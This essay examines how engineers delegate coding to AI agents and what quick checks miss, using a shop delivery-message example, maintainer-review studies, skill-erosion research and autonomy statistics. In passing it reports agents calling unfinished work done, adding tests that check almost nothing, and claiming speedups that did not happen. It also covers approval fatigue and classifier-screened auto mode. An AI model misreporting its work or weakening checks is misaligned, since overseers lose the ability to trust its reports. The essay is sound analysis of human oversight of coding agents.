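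Counts of reverts and repairs include only the faults that somebody noticed. To look for others, an engineer can occasionally pick a change that passed a quick check a month ago and read every line of it. If the engineer finds, for example, a filter that hides jackets still available in large, they know which test to add and which other filters to check.

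## Errors that quick checks miss

A quick check shows whether a change does what the engineer thought to ask for. It misses many serious faults, such as when the change doesn't use existing code that it should have, or makes the program allow something nobody wanted.

### Eight lines that pass every test

Suppose the online shop delivers free from €50 and wants the basket page to show customers how much more they need to spend. An agent writes this function:

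```python
def delivery_message(basket):
    total = 0
    for item in basket.items:
        total = total + item.price * item.quantity
    if total >= 50:
        return "Free delivery"
    missing = 50 - total
    return f"Spend €{missing:.2f} more for free delivery"
```

It also writes three tests, for baskets worth €0, €49 and €50, and all of them pass. The engineer puts a few products in a basket, sees the message change at €50 and reads the function, which takes half a minute. It is short and clear, and the engineer merges it.

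But the checkout already has a function that calculates the delivery charge. It subtracts vouchers before it compares the total with the free-delivery limit, and it reads that limit from a settings page that the marketing team can edit. A customer with €55 of goods and a €10 voucher will see "Free delivery" in the basket and then have to pay for delivery at checkout. If marketing raises the limit to €60 in January, the basket page will also be wrong for every order between €50 and €60.

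One more test would have caught the voucher bug. The second copy of the delivery rule would be bad design even if the agent had remembered vouchers, because somebody would have to change both copies whenever the shop changed the rule. A better version would call the checkout's function. Both versions would pass the same three tests, so the tests can't show which one the agent wrote.

Reading the diff doesn't help much either, because the checkout's function is in a file the agent never touched. An engineer would have to know about that function or search the codebase for "delivery". A more useful test would create several orders, some with vouchers, and change the limit halfway through. It would then check that the basket page shows "Free delivery" exactly when the checkout charges nothing.

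### Plausible code and weak tests

In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% often received plausible but wrong output. A reviewer often notices a beginner's mistake because the code around it is clumsy too. An agent's wrong code tends to have the same sensible names and tidy layout as its correct code, so the reviewer doesn't have that clue.

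Tests that an agent adds may also check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks of the result or none at all. A test with no such check passes unless the program crashes. The figure may overstate the problem, because some of these changes may only have adjusted test data for checks elsewhere in the file. Still, a reviewer who sees "tests added" in a summary can't tell how much the tests check without reading them. Agents' summaries need checking as well, because agents sometimes report unfinished work as done.

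Even a claim that is easy to check can go unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make software faster, including 30 that projects had merged. Nine of those 30 either didn't significantly speed up the main task they targeted or slowed it down, which somebody could have found by timing the program before and after the change. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests never reached. In most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they were no evidence of an improvement.

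### Duplicated functions and needless complexity

Agents commonly duplicate existing logic, as in the delivery message example. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 series of five related tasks in real Python projects. Each task built on the project and on the agent's own earlier work. The study counted an existing function as duplicated if the agent's code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it was built from. By that measure, agents had duplicated existing logic in 13.8% of the series after the first task and 50.8% after the fifth. The share of tests they passed hardly changed, because a duplicate usually works.

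The rise is less alarming than it looks. A series counts as duplicated for good after a single case, so the share can only go up. If every task carried the same 13.8% risk, about 52% of the series would contain a duplicate after five tasks, which is almost exactly the observed share. However, agents did get worse at reusing their own code. At first they called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written, but by the end they called only 69.1%.

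The agents had opened the code of at least 98.9% of those functions, and their instructions listed the functions and encouraged reuse. An engineer therefore can't assume that an agent will use a function just because the prompt mentions it, but can quickly check by looking for a call to it in the diff.

Reviewers don't seem to hold duplication against agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests to one project with the functions already there. On average, the closest match scored 1.87 times as high for agents as for people. Yet in a wider set of Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than their comments on people's. The researchers suspect that reviewers miss the duplicates because the code looks fine. That may be right, but reviewers can also point out duplicates politely,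 and the study didn't count how often they did.

Needless complexity is easier to see, but reviewers have more trouble objecting to it. An agent asked for the delivery message might build a general system for basket notices, with a settings file and support for notices nobody has planned. Each part works, so a reviewer who objected would have to argue that the shop will never need the extra features. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 41% often encountered over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Most codebases grow more complex with age, so agents may not have caused all of the change that the 65% noticed.

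### Faults in what the program allows

Security flaws often survive quick checks because people test that authorized users can do something but forget to test whether unauthorized users can too. Suppose an agent builds a page that shows a customer's order, with the order number in the URL. The engineer logs in, opens an order and sees the correct item and price, whether or not the code checks that the order belongs to the person viewing it. Without that check, any customer can change the number in the URL and read a stranger's name and home address.

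An agent's actions while it works can cause harm that doesn't appear in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference is small enough to be chance, so a manager can't infer from an engineer's careful code review that the engineer watches the agent's actions just as closely.

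### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, decide whether a change is good enough to keep. METR has twice compared their standards with automated tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the maintainers' own tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff examined 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other problems such as code that was hard to read, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four, about a third of the time the task had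 originally taken.

The sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually strict standards. Several of the faults were also easy to notice, since anyone can see that documentation is missing and ask the agent to write it. The hard-to-read code and the wrong result are better examples of faults that tests can miss.

The second study, METR (2026), was larger and fairer. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turned a 34% acceptance rate into a score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing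 work. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests.

Maintainers rejected some of the code because it was poorly written, for example long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions. They rejected other changes that passed the tests but broke something else or didn't solve the problem. They also rejected almost a third of the human-written code, so some of these rejections must reflect personal taste.

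The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Today's agents would probably do better, but nobody has repeated the study with them.

### What happens to the code afterwards

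If checks miss many faults, projects should have more trouble with their code after they adopt agents. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed 518 open-source projects that began using agents, mostly in mid-2025, and compared how their code changed with how it changed in similar projects that hadn't adopted agents. Adjusted for the amount of code, warnings from a tool that scans for likely problems rose by about 18%, and a complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 39%. But in projects that had already used AI in their code editors, the rise in warnings could be chance, and complexity was already higher two months before the projects adopted agents. Agents may therefore have caused only part of the increase.

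The study found no clear change in duplicated lines, which seems to contradict the evidence on reuse. This may be because common duplication tools look for matching text. The basket page's delivery rule has the same purpose as the checkout's but shares hardly any lines with it, so such a tool wouldn't report it as a duplicate.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked each line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones overall, but they fixed faults in agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses. For each additional ten percentage points of a project's changes that were merged without review, the burden of maintaining agents' code was about 6% higher. This is consistent with review catching some of the faults, although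 projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

The 46% figure depends on which later changes are counted as corrections. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied the same design to other data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* and also found no clear difference in how long agents' code lasted. But whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how they classified the changes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules for most changes and a language model for unclear ones, and the resulting labels closely matched those one author assigned to a sample of 100. Their result is plausible but needs confirmation.

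In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote parts of existing programs until they passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on both versions. It usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors.

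An engineer writing a shop's postage function might make it stop with an error if it doesn't recognise the delivery zone, while an agent might make it return a charge of zero. Tests that use only known zones pass either way. But if a later feature relies on that error to warn staff about bad addresses, they will get no warning with the agent's version.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own earlier changes than when building on developers' changes. But two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. When the agent-written code passed all of those tests and hadn't already completed the next task, agents did at least as well with that code as with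 developers' code.

The projects in this study were small, typically about 1,700 lines of code, and a typical change was 17 lines. Patel and colleagues saw their largest drop on tasks that came from professional codebases and often involved several files. Passing tests may therefore be good evidence in a small project with thorough tests and weaker evidence in a large one, where more code depends on behaviour that nobody has tested.

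In both experiments, agents did the follow-up work. In an earlier randomised trial, people did it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no reliable evidence that code written with AI assistance took others more or less time to develop further. This is the best evidence against the view that AI-written code is generally a burden, but the trial tested assistants from before agents were common.

### The paradox of supervision

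Engineers who have worked on the checkout themselves are the most likely to notice the second delivery rule. Anthropic calls the resulting problem the "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer interviewed in August 2025 worried more about being unable to use Claude safely than about being unable to work without it. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, and could no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

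Better agents don't necessarily solve this, because the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983, in a paper on industrial automation that Wu and colleagues cite. To take an invented example, if an agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong and an engineer in good practice catches 16 of the errors, four get through. If a new agent gets only ten wrong, but the engineer is out of practice and catches half, five get through.

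Some of Anthropic's engineers disagreed. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". A third rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day return to how it was before AI. That is a good answer to the fear of being unable to write code by hand, but a weaker one to the concern about supervision, because engineers need to recognise a bad solution even if they never write code themselves again.

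Engineers may not need every skill to supervise agents. One engineer had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Programmers also stopped managing memory by hand when newer languages did it for them, and most now supervise software well enough without that knowledge. The comparison is limited because those languages manage memory by fixed rules, while an agent may solve the same problem differently each time.

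Controlled experiments give some support to the worry. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, professional engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment for Anthropic who learned a library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the average AI user would score below roughly three-quarters of the people who worked without it.

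Engineers who questioned the AI and worked through the problem seemed to keep more of their learning as a result than those who handed the work over. But they chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable engineers may just have asked more questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help.

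Other results in the review are mixed. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI improved performance while people were using it but harmed their performance once it was removed, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who had used it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away.

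The experiments suggest that people learn less when they delegate than when they ask for explanations. They are weak evidence of how quickly experienced engineers forget what they already know, because participants were learning something new, mostly over a short time. The closest evidence on supervision comes from an experiment by Oertel and colleagues. Participants found more planted faults in code they had written than in code they had generated.

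Solving an occasional problem by hand is a precaution that takes little effort. An engineer at Anthropic sometimes does this even when Claude could easily solve the problem, because "it helps me keep myself sharp". At the shop, a sensible choice would be a problem in the checkout or another part of the system that many changes depend on, because knowing that code helps with later reviews.

### When a task only looks easy to check

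The delivery message met nearly every condition that engineers give for handing over a task. It was small and dull, its result was visible, and someone could say what the right message was for any basket. But it was hard to check because it had to agree with the checkout.

"Delegate what is easy to check" is a good rule for standalone work, such as a throwaway script or a function that turns text into a date. For work that has to fit with other code, an engineer should first ask how the result could be wrong and still pass the check. If they quickly think of a way, the check is too weak, and a two-minute look may save less time than a later repair takes.

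Engineers can often make such a task easy to check. The engineer could name the checkout's function in the request and then look for a call to it in the diff. This takes seconds, but the engineer has to know that the function exists.

These signs suggest that a task is harder to check than it looks:

- The new code works out something that another part of the program also needs to know, such as a price, a deadline or a customer's status.
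- It contains a fixed number, like the 50 in the delivery message, that someone outside the team might want to change.
- The agent wrote both the code and the tests, and nobody has seen the tests fail.
- The change controls who may see or do something, but the tests only try people who are allowed to.
- The code continues with a default value where the old version stopped with an error.
- The agent reports that the program is now faster or safer, and nobody has measured it.
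- The engineer can describe a correct result but has no idea what a subtly wrong one would look like.

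## When engineers hand over more

Engineers keep revising their view of what an agent can safely do. Many of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in August 2025 started with simple requests and handed over harder work as they kept getting good results. One began by asking AI tools basic questions about the programming language Rust and had recently been using Claude Code "for all my coding".

Another engineer compared the process to learning to rely on Google Maps. At first they used the map only for unknown routes, just as they let Claude write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they did. Later they used it on routes where only the last mile was unfamiliar. Now they use it even for their daily commute, take whatever route it suggests and "just trust that it considered all options".

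The comparison works well for a task like the date parser, because the engineer soon finds out whether the code works, just as a driver finds out whether the route leads to the right place. It works less well for design. The driver still chooses the destination, and a wrong turn adds ten minutes to the trip, but a bad choice about how to store addresses may take weeks to fix two years later.

A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that gets one task in ten wrong has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row without a mistake. If the engineer notices only half of its mistakes, there is a 36% chance that all 20 results will look correct. Twenty good unit tests are little evidence of how well the agent would design a data model, so trust based on one kind of work shouldn't automatically extend to another.

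### What 200,000 transcripts can show

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025:

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share involving design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Share involving new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
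| Estimated difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Staff were clearly letting Claude do more between instructions, and on harder tasks. Design and planning rose tenfold as a share of Claude's tasks, but this doesn't establish that staff were giving up design too, because the share doesn't measure how much design they still did themselves.

Design work can make up a larger share of sessions even if the number of design sessions stays the same. If ten sessions in 1,000 concern design, the share is 1%. If people then move most of their other work to a different tool, leaving 101 sessions, the same ten make up 9.9%. Anthropic's staff were using Claude much more than a year earlier, so the amount of design work in the transcripts probably did grow. But the company warns that its samples measure only relative changes, and that teams may have started using Claude for different things.

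The label also doesn't show who made the decision. One engineer at the online shop might ask Claude for three ways to store addresses, reject two and rework the third. Another might tell it to store them however it thinks best. Both sessions count as design. Telling them apart requires counting how many decisions the engineer made and how many Claude made. In the later study of 400,000 sessions, people still made most of the planning decisions.

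### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers' habits change with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

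These findings are consistent. Suppose an agent is about to edit the shop's payment code, which has nothing to do with its task. An engineer who approves every action can refuse the edit when the agent asks. An engineer who has switched approval off has to press a key to stop it, which the study counts as an interruption. The two engineers may be equally watchful, so higher interruption rates don't prove that experienced users pay closer attention, though they suggest that many still watch what the agent does. Neither rate measures how carefully anyone read the finished diff.

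Growing trust may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval, either. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent disappointing would have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more independence than people gave them. That is plausible, but people also take time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do, so the rise would be steady even if better models were the whole cause.

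Automatic approval has since become a poor measure of trust. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026 (Vonk, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier model screens each action for danger, replacing most requests for permission. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of those requests anyway. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying attention to what they approve. An engineer who keeps the default may have decided to trust the agent or may never have thought about the setting.

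### Who accepts more autonomy

In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, developers with more experience using AI tools were willing to accept more autonomy from AI, but those with more years in software were not clearly more or less willing. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were about 30% higher for developers one standard deviation above the average in AI experience, and about 39% higher for those equally far above the average in risk tolerance. The estimated odds were 10% lower for developers with more software experience, but the plausible range ran from 28% lower to 14% higher, so the true difference could easily be zero. Enthusiasm for new technology made no clear difference either.

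One developer with a lot of AI experience and a high tolerance for risk thought AI should take over development in general. This developer wrote that if a person can describe what needs doing, the implementation "shouldn't require too much oversight", though somebody still has to decide what needs doing. Another developer, with the lowest risk-tolerance score, wanted to be personally confident that technical work was correct and seldom felt that way after relying heavily on AI.

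Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show that practice with AI changes what anyone is willing to hand over. Some members of a sceptical team may remain sceptical even if their manager gives them more practice with agents.

Choudhuri and colleagues also warn engineers against defining their role by what AI can't do yet. They call this a "shrinking fence", because each new model can do more of the work inside it. They recommend defining the role by the judgement it requires and writing that into job descriptions and promotion criteria. This would protect an engineer's sense of purpose better than a list of tasks forbidden to AI, but it assumes that employers will keep paying for a person's judgement when an agent's is nearly as good.

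### Making more work safe to hand over

Engineers can often hand over more work without waiting for a better model, by changing the task so that the agent's work is easier to check or its mistakes are easier to undo. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter from the software company PostHog, argues that an agent can work unsupervised when both are easy and should only assist when neither is. A better model also makes fewer of the mistakes that slip past a check, so Yoon goes too far in arguing that the right amount of autonomy has nothing to do with the model.

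Suppose the shop wants to email customers when a sold-out product comes back into stock. The engineer could start by writing acceptance tests, which specify what the finished feature must do. A customer who asked about a medium jacket should get one email when a medium arrives, none when only a large arrives, and none after withdrawing the request. The agent can run these tests and fix most failures before the engineer looks at anything, so the engineer doesn't have to try each case by hand. Because the engineer writes the tests before the code exists, they can't just describe whatever the agent built.

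The engineer can also turn a design rule into an automatic check. In the shop's software, one function decides whether a product is in stock, and every other part of the program is supposed to call it. A short script can search each change for code that reads the warehouse's stock table directly, and block the merge if it finds any. Without the script, a reviewer would have to spot each violation, and the basket's duplicate delivery rule got through because no reviewer spotted it.

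Making the change reversible limits the damage from mistakes. The engineer can add a switch that turns the feature off at once, and keep customers' requests in a table that no other part of the program uses. The shop can't recall an email, so for the first week it could send the messages only to its own staff.

Finally, the engineer can restrict what the agent can access and edit. If it works with made-up customer records and has no password for the mail server, it can't email 40,000 real people during a test. If it has no permission to edit the checkout, the engineer doesn't have to look for changes there. PostHog does something similar at the review stage, where an agent approves pull requests but passes any that contain certain keywords to a person. Restrictions take some upkeep. Anthropic describes a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because engineers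 have to reconfigure it for each new capability.

This table estimates how many minutes the task takes as the engineer adds each measure in turn, using the same terms as the earlier inequality. The numbers are invented, and doing the work by hand would take 90 minutes.

| Measures in place | Specifying | Checking | Repairs | Unnoticed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | 94 |
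| Acceptance tests | 25 | 25 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.06 × 300 = 18 | 71 |
| Plus the stock rule | 25 | 15 | 3 | 0.04 × 300 = 12 | 55 |
| Plus the switch | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 52 |
| Plus limits on access | 30 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 47 |

With no measures in place, the engineer should do the work by hand. With all of them, handing it over takes about half as long as doing it by hand. The table leaves out the time needed to set up the stock check and the access limits, perhaps 35 minutes in total. Including that time, the first task would take 82 minutes, barely less than by hand, and most of the gain would come from later tasks that use the same set-up. The switch would have saved 15 minutes on its own, but it saves only three here because the tests and the stock rule have already made unnoticed errors rare.

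Someone still has to decide what the shop should build. If ten jackets arrive and 500 people are waiting, the shop could email all of them and disappoint 490, or email the first ten and risk leaving jackets unsold. A test can check that the code follows either policy, but not which one the shop should use. The switch also can't recover information the shop never collected, such as which sizes people wanted if each request recorded only the product.

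Design rules can also go out of date. Suppose the shop opens a second warehouse that delivers only within its own region. Whether a jacket is in stock then depends on where the customer lives, and the automatic check may block the right change. Somebody has to notice that the rule is wrong, not the code. So an engineer can let an agent follow design decisions long before letting it make them.

### What agents could do by late 2026

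Agents have improved very quickly on tasks with checkable answers. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Most of the interviews and surveys about delegation are therefore about much weaker agents than today's.

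Engineers still need to check a model's work when its horizon gets longer. A model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its horizon, and a failed attempt at a 27-hour task can leave a lot of code to inspect. Longer tasks are worth handing over when an engineer can tell whether the model succeeded without reading all the code, which depends on tests and similar measures as well as on the model.

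Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but were still weak at them. When models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, for example, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Like software design, this task calls for judgement about what is worth building.

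In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

The gap probably exists because AI companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and is easiest where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and gave the same reason. Engineers are also more willing to hand over tasks whose results are easy to check. Agents will therefore tend to improve fastest at the work engineers already give them, which could preserve the present division of labour even while agents get better at everything.

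Success on benchmarks may also exaggerate how much people can hand over at work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with projections based on METR's benchmark. The projected length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. Part of this gap may arise because real work includes jobs that nobody could have completed as described, which benchmark designers try to leave out. Even so, an engineer should try an agent on a few tasks from their own codebase before relying on a benchmark.

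### Whether engineers now hand over design

Some engineers have largely stopped writing code, including about a fifth of the developers in the JetBrains survey. In August 2025, one of Anthropic's interviewees estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. But engineers who write no code may still make every design decision, so these accounts aren't evidence that engineers have handed over design.

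The most direct first-hand evidence comes from people who no longer review plans. Vonk stopped using Claude Code's plan mode in June 2026 and moved everything into auto mode, accepting responsibility if anything went wrong. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, and that share presumably includes some design. However, Vonk may settle the design in conversation before the agent starts, and Anthropic's staff know their tools better than almost anyone.

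Other evidence suggests that most engineers are keeping design work. In August and September 2026, developers still gave agents high autonomy less often for planning than for any other activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but added that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The most advanced arrangement in Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) has a manager agent that delegates to other agents, checks their work and brings a person only the decisions that need human input.

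Users' responses to plans also suggest that they still make design decisions. Vonk cites another Anthropic figure, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take an action. People who click through permission requests evidently do read plans. A rejection rate 13 times as high is hard to explain if they had stopped making design decisions, although those who ask for plans may care about design more than most, and a rejection might mean only that someone wanted a small change.

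A randomised trial gives more reason to doubt that people who approve a decision have really made it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, each equally likely to be assigned, analysts who ignored the agent's advice would have chosen the assigned one only about half the time.

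The analysts weren't designing software, and they may have seen little reason to argue if both options were reasonable. But many software design choices also have more than one reasonable option. An engineer who asks an agent whether requests for the medium jacket should have their own table will often get a sensible answer with good reasons. If the engineer agrees, a survey will record that they kept the decision, even though they might have chosen the opposite if the agent had recommended it.

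Engineers may reject a plan they dislike and still adopt most of the agent's preferences where they have none of their own, which could reconcile the surveys with the signs of change. To find out how common this is, researchers could repeat the trial with software engineers, assign the agent a data model to recommend, and see how often the engineers choose it. An individual engineer can write down a preferred design before asking the agent for one, then track how often the agent changes their mind and whether they can explain why.
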